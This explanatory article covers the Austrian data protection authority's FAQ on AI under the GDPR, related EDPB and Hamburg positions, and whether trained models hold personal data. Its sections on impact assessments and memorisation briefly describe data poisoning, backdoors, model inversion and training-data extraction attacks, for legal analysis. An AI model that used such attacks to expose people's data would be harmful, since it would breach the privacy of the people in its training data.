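# The Austrian Data Protection Authority's FAQ on artificial intelligence and data protection

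## Spring 2024: why the authority published guidance on AI

The Datenschutzbehörde (DSB), Austria's data protection authority, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data across the European Union since 2018. Since spring 2024, the DSB has kept an FAQ on its website about how the GDPR applies to artificial intelligence. The FAQ is for companies and public bodies that train or use AI systems.

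Questions about personal data come up at almost every stage of an AI system's life. A developer who collects web pages to train a language model also collects names, opinions and photographs. A company that gives its staff a chatbot may later find customer files in the prompts. The output can also contain true or false information about real people. The GDPR has no chapter on AI. The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which sets rules for AI systems and models by level of risk, came later and left the GDPR in place, so developers and companies needed an explanation of how the two laws fit together.

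### The authority and its powers

A single head runs the DSB, and no minister supervises its work. Matthias Schmidl has held the post since 1 January 2024. His predecessor, Andrea Jelinek, led the authority from 2014 until she retired in October 2023, according to the Datenschutzbehörde's *Newsletter 4/2023* (2023). The DSB decides complaints, opens investigations on its own initiative and receives reports of data breaches. If it finds an infringement, Article 58(2) GDPR allows it to issue a warning or reprimand, order that the processing be changed, restricted or stopped, or impose a fine. The maximum fine for the most serious infringements is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

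Two cases from early 2024 illustrate the DSB's milder measures. According to the Datenschutzbehörde's *Newsletter 1/2024* (2024), the DSB found in January that a municipality had given a woman's registered address to a detective agency without checking whether the agency had a legitimate reason to ask, and ordered the municipality to introduce proper checks. In April it issued a formal warning about a planned regional register of abortions. The planners regarded the entries as anonymous, but the DSB seriously doubted that grouping health data by age band would hide every woman's identity, and it saw no suitable legal basis for the project.

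The Datenschutzbehörde is short of staff. At the end of 2024 it had 72 people, 19 of them trainees, and more than 100 open cases for each legal officer, according to its annual report, *Datenschutzbericht 2024* (2025). Individual complaints had risen by 769% since 2017. The authority cannot advise every company that wants to buy a chatbot, but a public FAQ can answer many of them at once with little staff time.

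### The GDPR's basic terms

An employer might use AI software to sort job applications. The CVs are personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and the applicants are the data subjects. The employer is the controller because it decides why and how to process the data. It remains the controller if a software company runs the tool on its instructions, and the GDPR calls such a company a processor.

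The employer needs a legal basis to process personal data. Article 6(1) lists six: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. Relying on legitimate interests requires a real interest, processing that is necessary for it, and a balance against the interests of the data subject. Article 9 forbids processing special categories of data, including health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation, unless one of a closed list of exceptions applies. The controller needs that exception in addition to the Article 6 basis. An employer can process such data unintentionally, for example when a CV mentions a disability or a term on the works council for a union.

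Having a legal basis is only the beginning, since the principles in Article 5 apply to all processing, whatever its basis.

| Principle | What the controller must do |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness, transparency | Have a legal basis, treat people fairly, tell them what happens to their data |
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for stated purposes and avoid reuse that clashes with them |
| Data minimisation | Use no more data than the purpose needs |
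| Accuracy | Keep data correct, and fix or erase what is wrong |
| Storage limitation | Keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose needs |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Protect data against leaks, loss and tampering |
| Accountability | Be able to prove compliance with all of the above |

### From the ChatGPT task force to the FAQ

Austria's government held early on that data protection law covered AI without amendment. In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, members of parliament asked the justice ministry what OpenAI's tools would mean for its work. The minister, Zadić (2023), replied on 24 April that data protection law is technology-neutral, so the principles in Article 5 GDPR, the rights of data subjects and the limits on automated decisions apply to AI as to anything else. She also pointed to an ordinance in which the DSB had already named the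 use of AI as a reason to carry out a data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that Article 35 GDPR requires before high-risk processing.

That same month the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's data protection authorities agree on common positions, set up a task force on ChatGPT. Jelinek, the head of the Austrian authority, chaired the board at the time. Italy's regulator had just ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the other authorities wanted to coordinate their responses. The task force published a report in May 2024 that included a passage on the accuracy of ChatGPT's output.

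Schmidl set out the DSB's new priorities at a reception in February 2024. He wanted more awareness-raising, closer contact with business and labour organisations, and closer cooperation with Austria's other regulators, provided that each kept to its own field. That condition soon became relevant to AI, because the government had placed an AI service desk at RTR, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, to inform the public about AI and the AI Act. In *KI-VO und Datenregulierung*, a talk at the Vienna Chamber of Labour, Schmidl (2026) said that the DSB alone is responsible for providing information on how the GDPR relates to AI and the AI Act, and that it therefore published its own questions and answers, in coordination with the service desk.

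The Vienna law firm DORDA welcomed the FAQ in *Austrian Data Protection Authority publishes FAQ on artificial intelligence*, but noted that authorities in France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands had been offering similar guidance for some time.

The exact launch date of the FAQ is uncertain. The Datenschutzbehörde (DSB) linked to it in a circular of 28 May 2024 and promised to extend it soon. The DSB's *Newsletter 2/2024* (2024) presents the FAQ and the circulars together as "first information" prompted by the formal adoption of the AI Act on 21 May. Taken literally, this means the FAQ went online between 21 and 28 May, though an earlier, shorter version may have existed. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the FAQ under January 2025, which cannot be the date of the first edition but may reflect a revision or the new website that the DSB had launched the month before.

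The date matters because the FAQ's text changes. In a January 2026 letter, the Datenschutzbehörde (2026) described the FAQ as continuously updated, and it publishes no history of the changes. Readers who want the 2024 wording have to rely on material that copied it at the time. For example, slides from Digitalakademie@bw (2024), a training body in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, quote from the FAQ under the heading of data accuracy.

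### The circular of 28 May 2024

A week after the AI Act was adopted, the Datenschutzbehörde (2024) sent private-sector controllers a four-page circular signed by Schmidl. It also sent one to public bodies, and it hoped that the chambers of commerce and labour and the federation of industry would pass such information on to their members. The circular is the most reliable record of the authority's thinking that spring because it is dated and its text is fixed, while the FAQ changes.

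The argument starts from Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which leaves unchanged both the work of the DSB and the duties that providers and users of AI systems have as controllers or processors. The two laws therefore apply in parallel whenever an AI system processes personal data. In the case of the employer with the recruitment software, the AI Act classes the software as high-risk and requires its maker to provide things like technical documentation and a design that allows human oversight. The GDPR requires the employer to have a legal basis for feeding the applicants' CVs into the system. Compliance with one law does not establish compliance with the other.

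According to the circular, anyone who processes personal data while developing, refining or using an AI system needs at least one of the six legal grounds in Article 6(1), plus an exception under Article 9(2) for special categories of data. Companies must therefore consider data protection when they build or choose a system.

The DSB then says that the GDPR does not obstruct new technology, particularly AI, because Articles 5 and 6(1) leave enough room to develop and operate it lawfully. This expresses the authority's attitude as much as the law, since the circular contains no example of a training run or product that would comply, and the DSB does not specify there which of the six legal grounds could cover a model trained on scraped web pages. DORDA found a more concrete sign in the early FAQ, where the authority accepted legitimate interests as a possible ground.

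Without a suitable legal basis, the processing can be unlawful, and so can the use of the AI system. The controller must show that a basis exists. The DSB cites a judgment of the EU Court of Justice of 14 March 2024 (C-46/23) on this point, and the accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR supports it. A company that cannot document why it was entitled to put customer records into a model is therefore at legal risk even if nobody can prove that it did anything wrong. I would read the friendly sentence about innovation together with this requirement, since the GDPR leaves room only for those who can show that they stayed within its limits.

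The DSB cites the "AMS algorithm", which Austria's employment service wanted to use to assess jobseekers' chances, as a cautionary example. It also includes a reminder about automated decisions under Article 22 GDPR, such as an online loan or an online hiring process with no human involved. For details of how the two laws interact, the circular refers to guidelines that the EDPB had made a priority for 2024 to 2027. In March 2026 Schmidl still described them as work in progress.

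According to the last paragraph, EU law obliges the DSB to use a corrective power if it concludes in a proceeding that an AI system does not comply with the GDPR. The DSB can choose which power to use, and the options can include a fine.

The Court of Justice has since loosened that rule. In *Land Hessen* (C-768/21), decided on 26 September 2024, a savings bank employee had looked up a customer's data without authorisation and the bank had dealt with the matter itself. The court held that an authority need not use a corrective power where doing so is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate to remedy the shortcoming and enforce the regulation. A controller that has already stopped an infringement and made sure it will not recur may therefore be treated more leniently than the circular suggests. Under a screening system it introduced in 2024, the DSB can also respond to a tip-off by sending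 the controller a letter that identifies the suspected breach and the relevant law, without opening an investigation.

### Where the AI Act takes precedence

Parallel application has two exceptions, which the circular does not mention. In his 2026 talk, Schmidl said that the AI Act is *lex specialis* to the GDPR, a more specific rule that prevails over the general one, only in Article 10(5) and Article 59. Article 2(7) of the Act supports this reading, because it makes an exception for exactly those two provisions.

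Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For example, the maker of recruitment software may need to know applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether the software treats ethnic groups differently, but Article 9 GDPR normally prohibits processing such data. Providers may rely on Article 10(5) only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate. They must tightly control access, share the data with no other party, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In 2024 the Datenschutzbehörde described Article 10(5) as an exception to the ban on processing such data. Providers must still comply with the rest of the GDPR.

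Article 59 concerns regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. The article allows these companies to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, which would otherwise conflict with the principle of purpose limitation. The system must serve a substantial public interest in a listed field, such as public health, environmental protection, energy, transport or public administration. The developer may use personal data only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. It must keep the data in an isolated environment, must not let the processing lead to decisions about the people concerned, and must delete the data at the end.

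Neither article provides an exception for a company that wants to train a general chatbot on the open web or an office that wants to summarise customer letters, so the ordinary GDPR rules apply to them in full. The scope of the exceptions may also change. The Bavarian commissioner for data protection in the public sector (Bayerischer Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz) has noted that the European Commission proposed amendments to both laws on 19 November 2025, so anyone who relies on Article 10(5) should check its current wording.

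### How much weight the guidance carries

An FAQ or a circular binds neither courts nor controllers, so a company that follows the FAQ to the letter could still face a complaint. The DSB issued the circular under Article 57(1)(d) GDPR, which gives authorities the task of making controllers aware of their obligations. Those obligations come from the regulation, and the Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret it. Schmidl, too, promised only to raise awareness. In February 2024, as the Datenschutzbehörde reported, he said that the aim was not to answer every question in advance, to give comprehensive advice or to prevent the use of corrective powers.

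The municipality that gave out the woman's address defended itself by citing a 2015 interior ministry circular, which it took to mean that professional detectives need not prove their interest. The DSB held that this reading was wrong and found an infringement. Because the municipality had misread the circular, the case does not show how the DSB would treat someone who relied on guidance they had understood correctly.

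Courts can also disagree with the DSB, and its FAQ does not bind them. Anyone who receives a formal decision from the DSB can challenge it before the Federal Administrative Court, where one professional and two lay judges decide, and from there the case can go to Austria's highest courts. In 2024 the Federal Administrative Court cut many of the DSB's fines, one of them from €4 million to €50,000, even though the DSB says it calculates fines according to the EDPB's guidelines, which all of Europe's data protection authorities share.

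For controllers, the guidance is still the best available indication of how the DSB will decide a case. Most disputes start at the DSB and many will end there, and Schmidl, who signed the circular, is also responsible for the authority's decisions. A company can lawfully depart from the published view, but it should put its reasons in writing before it receives a complaint.

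## What the FAQ requires of organisations that train or use AI

Tobias Keber, Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner, gave a lecture on 18 July 2024 whose slides preserve some of the FAQ's 2024 wording. The slides, *KI, Datenschutz und öffentliche Verwaltung* (Keber, 2024), quote the Austrian answers on accuracy, fairness, transparency and automated decisions. DORDA's summary of the first edition is the best source for the answers on legal bases, purpose limitation and security, but it paraphrases them.

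Later changes to the FAQ are hard to trace. The DSB has renamed the page and moved it to a new address, probably when it launched its new website, which also rearranged the content, according to the Datenschutzbehörde's *DSB-Newsletter* (2025). Morrison Foerster, which dates the FAQ to January 2025, describes no revision. In November 2025, an index of AI guidance from Keber's office, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Orientierungshilfen-Navigator KI & Datenschutz (ONKIDA)* (2025), listed the FAQ as covering accuracy, purpose limitation, data minimisation, transparency and automated decisions. The FAQ covered the same subjects in 2024, but the DSB may have reworded any of the answers since. A company that relies on particular wording should keep a dated copy of the page.

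In one of the DSB's examples, an insurer puts an "intelligent chatbot" on its website for customer service, and customers regularly reveal personal data in their questions. The DSB uses the example only to illustrate fairness and transparency, but all the other duties would apply to the insurer too, for instance when a customer writes that she had a knee operation in March and asks whether her policy pays for physiotherapy.

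### A legal basis for each phase

According to DORDA, the DSB starts by dividing the life of an AI system into phases and finding a legal basis for each. For a large language model, the phases are collecting training data (including by web scraping, the automated copying of web pages), training the model, and operating the finished system.

The division matters because the controllers and the people affected differ from phase to phase. The company that built the model behind the chatbot may have scraped millions of forum posts. It has no contract with the people who wrote them and no practical way to ask for their consent, so legitimate interests are the realistic legal basis. The insurer that operates the chatbot has an easier basis, because answering a customer's question about her own policy is part of performing the contract. However, information about her knee operation is health data,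 so the insurer also needs an exception under Article 9, such as her explicit consent. If the insurer later uses old chats to fine-tune the model, it is the controller for a new round of training. The contract is unlikely to cover that, because the insurer does not need to train a model to answer her question about physiotherapy.

The DSB accepts legitimate interests as a legal basis depending on the case, which DORDA calls innovation-friendly. This is a smaller concession than it seems, because the GDPR never excluded private companies from this basis and "depending on the case" restates the balancing test that Article 6(1)(f) already requires. Legitimate interests are also not enough for processing special categories of data, since Article 9 contains no such exception. Article 9 does have an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, which may cover what a blogger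 writes about her own illness but does not cover what a neighbour writes about it.

Developers will need more guidance on legal bases than the FAQ provides. According to LfDI Baden-Württemberg, it makes only a general reference to them. The EDPB (2024) has since given authorities criteria for assessing legitimate interests in the development and use of AI models. The German law firm SKW Schwarz reports in *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Web Scraping in the Context of Generative AI* (2026) that the board presented its first concrete framework for scraping on 7 July 2026, more than two years after the FAQ went online.

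### Fairness and transparency

The DSB describes fairness as an overarching principle. A controller may not process personal data in a way that is unjustifiably disadvantageous, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading for the data subject. In particular, it may not shift its own risk to that person, "for instance through a notice in the terms and conditions".

The last rule addresses common claims by companies that users enter personal data at their own risk, or that users alone must ensure they may share what they type. The insurer can and should ask customers to leave medical details out of the chat. If a customer mentions her knee anyway, the insurer is still the controller of that information and has to protect it. The EDPB's ChatGPT task force also discussed this shifting of responsibility in its May 2024 report, so the rule is not unique to Austria.

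The FAQ closely links transparency to fairness. The insurer must tell customers exactly how it processes the data they enter, and the conversation must not have unforeseen or adverse consequences for them.

DORDA objects to both halves of that answer. It sees no duty to inform beyond those already in the GDPR, chiefly Articles 12 and following and the right of access in Article 15. It also finds "adverse consequences" unclear and would limit the term to the consequences of data processing, such as an unjustified automated decision, and exclude financial damage. The first objection is fair, since an FAQ cannot create duties. The second is partly right. If the chatbot wrongly promises cover and the customer pays for ten sessions herself, her remedy lies mainly in contract law. But if the insurer uses the knee operation she mentioned in the chat to raise her premium, the financial loss follows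 directly from an unexpected use of her data, which the DSB's definition of fairness forbids.

The Austrian railway group ÖBB's notice, *Chatbot Info Art 13 DSGVO*, is an example of such information. According to the notice, when the chatbot cannot help, ÖBB forwards the conversation by e-mail to the responsible service unit, which stores it in systems such as a ticket system. ÖBB also keeps conversations for quality assurance and documentation. The chatbot only provides information, and users cannot make legally binding declarations through it. This restriction helps meet the DSB's requirements, because a chat that cannot change anyone's contract is less likely to have consequences the user did not foresee.

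An insurer that buys its chatbot will often not know enough to write a notice of this kind. In joint guidance of 6 May 2024, quoted by Keber, Germany's data protection authorities say that controllers who do not develop an AI application themselves must make sure the provider gives them enough information to meet their transparency duties. The insurer should ask for this information before signing the contract.

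### Purpose limitation, minimisation and security

The first edition covered purpose limitation, data minimisation and storage limitation only briefly. DORDA reports little beyond the DSB's emphasis that the processing must be necessary for its purpose.

Other authorities explain how to define a purpose. The German guidance tells controllers to decide before deployment the fields and purposes for which they will use an AI application, since otherwise nobody can check whether the personal data are necessary. This is harder for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot foresee every use. For these models, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, considers it enough to name the type of system, such as a large language model, and list the reasonably foreseeable capabilities.

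Our insurer has at least three possible purposes: answering questions, improving the chatbot and setting premiums. Answering the physiotherapy question requires only the policy number and the kind of treatment, so the chatbot should not prompt the customer to upload the surgeon's report. The insurer may be justified in keeping the chat for some months to deal with complaints, but keeping it indefinitely because it might be useful for training is hard to reconcile with the principle of storage limitation.

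The DSB requires organisations to use tools that meet adequate security standards and do not disclose data to third parties unlawfully. As a negative example, it describes an online translation tool whose operator stores users' uploaded documents without sufficient protection, so that strangers gain access to them. An employee of the insurer who pastes a foreign hospital's letter into such a tool to settle a claim faster could cause a data breach, even if the company's official chatbot is secure. The insurer therefore has to decide which tools its staff may use and give them a safe alternative.

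### Automated decisions

Article 22 GDPR, as the DSB explains it in the July 2024 text, does not cover every automated decision. It covers those that particularly affect a person's legal position, such as the online loan and hiring decisions that the circular also mentions. A controller may make such a decision only in three situations:

- The decision is strictly necessary to conclude or perform a contract with the person.
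- A law permits it and contains adequate safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The DSB added the word "strictly"; Article 22(2)(a) requires only necessity. Given that wording, the DSB would presumably not be persuaded by the argument that automation is cheaper.

Even when an exception allows an automated decision, the controller must tell people that it is making one about them and explain its logic and intended effects. People can also contest the decision, give their point of view and demand that a human review it. These three rights do not apply in the same form where a law permits the decision, because that law must supply the safeguards.

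In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on how much a company must reveal about the logic of an automated decision. In the Austrian case (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Providing a complex formula is not enough. The Datenschutzbehörde's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026) includes the judgment among the year's important rulings, and also lists a DSB decision of 14 October 2025 on the same right to an explanation.

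The FAQ's example is a system that automatically excludes some job applications when they meet certain criteria. Because exclusion can have a legal effect or seriously impair the applicant, the DSB concludes that the employer "would have to examine" the requirements of Article 22. The German authorities are blunter about a similar case, treating it as an infringement if software evaluates all applications and sends out the interview invitations by itself. The Austrian wording leaves an employer room to argue for an exception, but explicit consent from someone who needs the job is rarely freely given. An employer has a better argument that automation is necessary if it receives forty thousand applications than if it receives forty, which staff could read.

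Having an employee click "confirm" does not solve the problem. The German guidance requires that the employee have real freedom to decide, and that understaffing, time pressure and opaque software not lead people to accept the machine's proposal unchecked. The EU court's broad interpretation of Article 22 in its SCHUFA ruling supports the same conclusion.

The insurer's chatbot makes no decision about a customer when it explains the policy's physiotherapy clause, but if it also rejects her claim, Article 22 probably applies. The contract exception will not be enough in that case, because the decision would rest on health data, for which Article 22(4) requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The DSB warns that after an infringement, the controller may also have to stop using the system in that form.

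### Accuracy: is a warning enough?

The DSB restates the accuracy principle, including the duty to take all reasonable measures to erase or correct wrong data. It notes that text generators regularly have trouble meeting this principle because their output is usually the statistically most likely text, which may not be factually correct.

A language model continues a text with words that fit the patterns in its training data. If thousands of pages mention a head of state's birthday, the most likely answer is also the true one. If little has been published about a person, the model has no such pattern but can still produce a plausible date. The DSB concludes that controllers must "in any case" inform data subjects that the results can be misleading and false.

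The EDPB's ChatGPT task force seems to take a stricter position in its report of 23 May 2024. It distinguishes input data (scraped material and users' prompts) from output data. It concedes that the purpose of the processing is to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to provide accurate facts, but says OpenAI must still comply with the accuracy principle. Warnings to users are helpful but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

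The wording of the two positions is compatible. "In any case" sets a minimum, and the DSB states the full duty to correct or erase just before it. But the warning is the only measure named in the FAQ's answer on accuracy, and DORDA's lawyers understood that answer as a recommendation to focus especially on informing people. A company that reads it the same way might only put a disclaimer under the chat window, which the task force considers inadequate.

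There are two further reasons not to rely on a disclaimer alone. Under the FAQ, a controller may not use its terms and conditions to shift risk to data subjects, so it can hardly use a disclaimer to make them bear the risk of false statements about themselves. A disclaimer also informs only the chatbot's user, and the person the false statements are about may never have opened the chatbot.

The CNIL recommends that developers correct errors when they clean training data, watch for outdated data and update it, for instance when a social network user moves house. The German authorities want the right to rectification to work in an AI application, by correcting data or by retraining or fine-tuning the model. They also tell users of such systems to check results about people, because acting on a false result can itself be unlawful. A simpler option for the insurer is to let the chatbot look up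 the customer's policy in the database and show her the entry, instead of generating an answer about her cover from probability. The task force's concession about ChatGPT's purpose would be of little use to the insurer, because its chatbot is meant to give customers correct information.

#### The birth-date complaint against OpenAI

Before the DSB circulated the FAQ, it received a complaint that raises the question directly. On 29 April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained about OpenAI on behalf of an unnamed public figure. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the person's date of birth incorrectly. According to noyb, OpenAI declined to correct or erase the date. It could block answers to prompts containing the complainant's name, but only by also blocking other information about them. noyb also alleged that OpenAI had not properly answered a request for access to the data,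 and asked the DSB to investigate, order compliance and impose a fine.

The DSB could uphold this complaint without departing from its guidance, because Article 16 GDPR gives people a right to have false data about them corrected, and nothing in the FAQ limits that right. The accuracy part of the complaint would be weak if a warning satisfied the accuracy principle, since OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but the complainant did not ask for a warning. OpenAI's best argument is that the word "reasonable" in Article 5 does not require a company to do what is technically impossible, and that blocking all of a chatbot's answers about a public figure would deprive everyone who wants to know about that person.

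In guidance quoted by Keber, the German authorities write that filters that suppress unwanted output generally do not count as erasure, because the data behind the output may remain available to the model. Filters can still help protect the person concerned. On that view, the blocking offered in the birth-date case would reduce the harm without fully meeting a demand for erasure.

The status of the complaint in December 2026 is uncertain. noyb expected the authorities to handle it through EU cooperation, and OpenAI had made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users in February 2024, so the Irish authority may have the leading role. The four decisions on individual complaints in the Datenschutzbehörde's 2025 activity report concern other matters, but the report presents only a selection, so the case may nonetheless be closed.

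### Impact assessments

In November 2025, LfDI Baden-Württemberg marked the FAQ as not covering data protection impact assessments. A reader who relies only on the FAQ could therefore miss one of the most demanding duties related to AI.

Article 35 GDPR identifies new technology as a likely source of high risk and always requires an impact assessment in three cases: extensive automated evaluation of people leading to legal or similarly significant decisions, large-scale processing of special categories of data or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The recruitment software falls under the first case if it rejects applicants by itself. The insurance chatbot may fall under the second once thousands of customers describe their illnesses to it.

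Each national authority must add its own list. The DSB's list is the 2018 ordinance that the justice minister cited in 2023. Several of its criteria are each sufficient on their own. One concerns new technologies, "in particular" the use of artificial intelligence, that make it difficult to estimate the effects on data subjects and society. Others count only in combination, such as extensive processing of sensitive data together with data about people who need special protection, including employees and patients.

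The criterion for an assessment is whether an AI tool's effects are difficult to estimate, and those of a spam filter are not, although the text can be read as requiring an assessment for every AI tool. A company that decides against an assessment should write down why. It should also be careful with the DSB's second ordinance, which exempts routine work such as customer administration, because a chatbot that evaluates customers' health problems goes well beyond such work.

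The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to data subjects and specify measures against them. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the controller must consult the DSB under Article 36 before the processing starts. The German authorities note that a company which did not build its AI system depends on the provider for much of this information, so it should choose a provider that supplies it.

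The CNIL's fifth how-to sheet on AI lists risks typical of AI, which Article 35 does not specify. Keber reproduces the list. It includes security risks, since attackers can poison training data, insert a backdoor or use a model's answers to reconstruct the data it was trained on (model inversion). It also covers risks to people who never use the system, who lose control over what they published when developers scrape the web. Another risk is automated discrimination, for example when a system performs worse for certain groups. The insurer would have to test whether its chatbot understands customers with limited German as well as it understands others.

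Another entry describes how a human decision can become automated in practice. Staff may be unable to judge the system's performance because it gives no confidence score or explanation, or they may fear trouble with their superiors if they overrule it. An insurer that uses AI to prepare claims decisions should therefore look at how its managers treat employees who disagree with the software's output, and record its findings in the assessment.

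The CNIL's list also includes invented content about real people, which can damage their reputation. An insurer that follows the list has to assess the risk of false answers before launch and specify measures against them. The FAQ's advice to warn data subjects does not require either step.

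## July 2024 to 2025: Hamburg, the EDPB and the CNIL on AI models

Every duty in the FAQ applies only when someone processes personal data. Training texts contain such data, and so do many prompts and answers. In 2024, Europe's data protection authorities disagreed about whether the model itself, a large file of numbers, also contains personal data. If it does, a company needs a legal basis even to store a copy on its server, and people can ask to have their data removed from the model. Otherwise, their rights cover only the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

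### How text becomes numbers

Before training, software called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, short fragments from a fixed set of tens of thousands. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), uses the invented name Mia Müller, which a typical tokenizer splits into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Each token gets a number, which the model converts into a vector, a list of values that places the token in relation to all the others. During training, the software compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one and adjusts billions of values, called parameters or weights, to make the right prediction more likely. After training, "ller" is likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts, and "he" in others, forming "Mühe", the German word for effort.

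The model may produce Mia Müller's address even though no table in it lists the address. If a passage appears often in the training texts, or is distinctive enough, training can make each of its tokens so probable after the preceding ones that the model, given the opening words, reproduces the rest exactly. Researchers call this memorisation. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said in July 2025 that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, and opened a public consultation on AI models.

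### Hamburg's three theses

The first thesis is that storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR, because the model contains no personal data. HmbBfDI starts from the words "relating to" in the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, and each of these refers to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. HmbBfDI argues that a fragment like "ller" refers to nobody, and that its closeness to "Mü" reflects a pattern in the German language. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because a key can restore an encrypted text in full and no such key exists for a model's training data. Denmark's authority had reached the same conclusion in October 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

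This argument's weakness is that it covers only individual tokens. Nobody claims that a single token is personal data, any more than a single digit of a phone number is. The difficult case is a model whose weights together produce the whole number after its owner's name.

For that case the Hamburg paper relies on the court's test of identifiability (C-582/14), under which a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate time, money or labour. Extracting training data usually takes a targeted attack. The attacker needs expertise and must get past safeguards, which may breach German criminal law. The attacker must also compare the output with the training data to tell a memorised passage from a coincidence. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 that an attack had cost them only $200. The commissioner replies that this figure covers only the queries, not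 the researchers' skill, time and pay or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

But researchers make that comparison to prove memorisation, and a stranger who wants Mia Müller's phone number can dial it without making the comparison. HmbBfDI also presents extraction as a problem of fine-tuned models, although Carlini and colleagues (2021), whose paper it cites, recovered names and phone numbers from GPT-2, a general-purpose model.

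According to the second thesis, if the model contains no personal data, data subjects cannot demand access to data in it or have such data corrected or erased, and the accuracy principle does not apply to the model. Data subjects still have these rights against the chatbot's operator for prompts and answers.

According to the third thesis, unlawful training does not make the later use of a model unlawful. Training must comply with the GDPR, but only the developer is responsible for an infringement at that stage. A company that buys the model can therefore use it even if the developer had no legal basis for the training. This helps buyers, who can seldom check what a model was trained on. They still have their own duties. The commissioner tells operators to adopt the developer's safeguards against extraction and add filters, and recommends that anyone who fine-tunes a model use as little personal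 data as possible.

In August 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* called the Hamburg finding controversial. Another German authority took a different view that October. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, Keber's office wrote that a person may be identifiable from numbers that encode data, so providers must assess whether third parties can obtain personal data as output.

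### December 2024: the EDPB's answer

Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many of the large American technology companies in Europe, asked the EDPB for an opinion on 4 September 2024 because the national authorities had no common position. It asked when a model counts as anonymous, how a controller can rely on legitimate interests during development and deployment, and how unlawful training affects a model's later use. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024, published in German as *Stellungnahme 28/2024 zu gewissen Datenschutzaspekten der Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten* (2024), on 17 December. The opinion gives authorities a framework for examining particular models and does not assess any specific product.

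#### When a model is anonymous

The EDPB (2024) writes that AI models trained with personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", so authorities have to assess each claim of anonymity separately. For a model to be considered anonymous, the likelihood that somebody extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that somebody obtains such data through queries, "intentionally or not". The assessment covers all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use.

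Hamburg had applied nearly the same test of means. The results differ partly because the board includes accidental disclosure. If a customer can ask an ordinary question and receive somebody's address, the effort an attack would take is irrelevant. The board also looks at the parameters as a whole and explains that information from the training data may remain absorbed in them in mathematical form.

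A controller that claims its model is anonymous has to back this up with documents. It can show, for example, that it limited the personal data it collected, made people in the data harder to identify before training, or tested the finished model against current attacks. *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises companies to set up a procedure for assessing anonymity. A developer that kept no records will struggle to prove anonymity afterwards, even if its model never leaks anything.

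#### Legitimate interests in three steps

A developer that relies on legitimate interests must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated, real and present. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify, as can improving threat detection in an information system. Collecting data for a product the company has not yet conceived cannot qualify, because the interest is speculative.

The next step is necessity, which means that the processing must serve the interest and there must be no less intrusive way to pursue it. The EDPB tells authorities to look closely at the amount of personal data. Training on forum posts with usernames would fail this step if the developer could train an equally good model without the usernames.

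Finally, the developer weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. Their reasonable expectations are important here. Someone who posts under her own name on a public news site is in a different position from someone who writes in a small forum with restrictive privacy settings, and some people do not know that their data are online. Extra safeguards can tip the balance towards the developer, but measures that the GDPR already requires do not count.

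The opinion leaves out special categories of data, which may be the greater obstacle to web scraping, except to recall a 2023 judgment about Meta (C-252/21). Under that judgment, if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at that moment, Article 9 prohibits the collection if it contains even one sensitive item, unless an exception applies. Text scraped from the open web will almost always contain such an item.

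#### Models trained unlawfully

Suppose a developer trains a model on forum posts it scraped without a legal basis, and personal data remain in the model. If the developer then uses the model to run its own chatbot, authorities decide case by case whether training and operation serve separate purposes and how far the missing legal basis affects the operation.

If the insurer from the FAQ's example deploys this model instead, authorities should consider whether the insurer assessed it appropriately beforehand. The insurer should have asked where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. Riskier deployments need a more thorough check, so a chatbot that discusses operations and illnesses needs a more thorough one than a tool that suggests titles for internal memos.

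If the developer instead anonymises the model before anyone deploys it, and the evidence shows that operating the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation and the earlier infringement does not affect it. Customers' prompts remain subject to the GDPR, but the earlier infringement does not make the insurer's handling of them unlawful.

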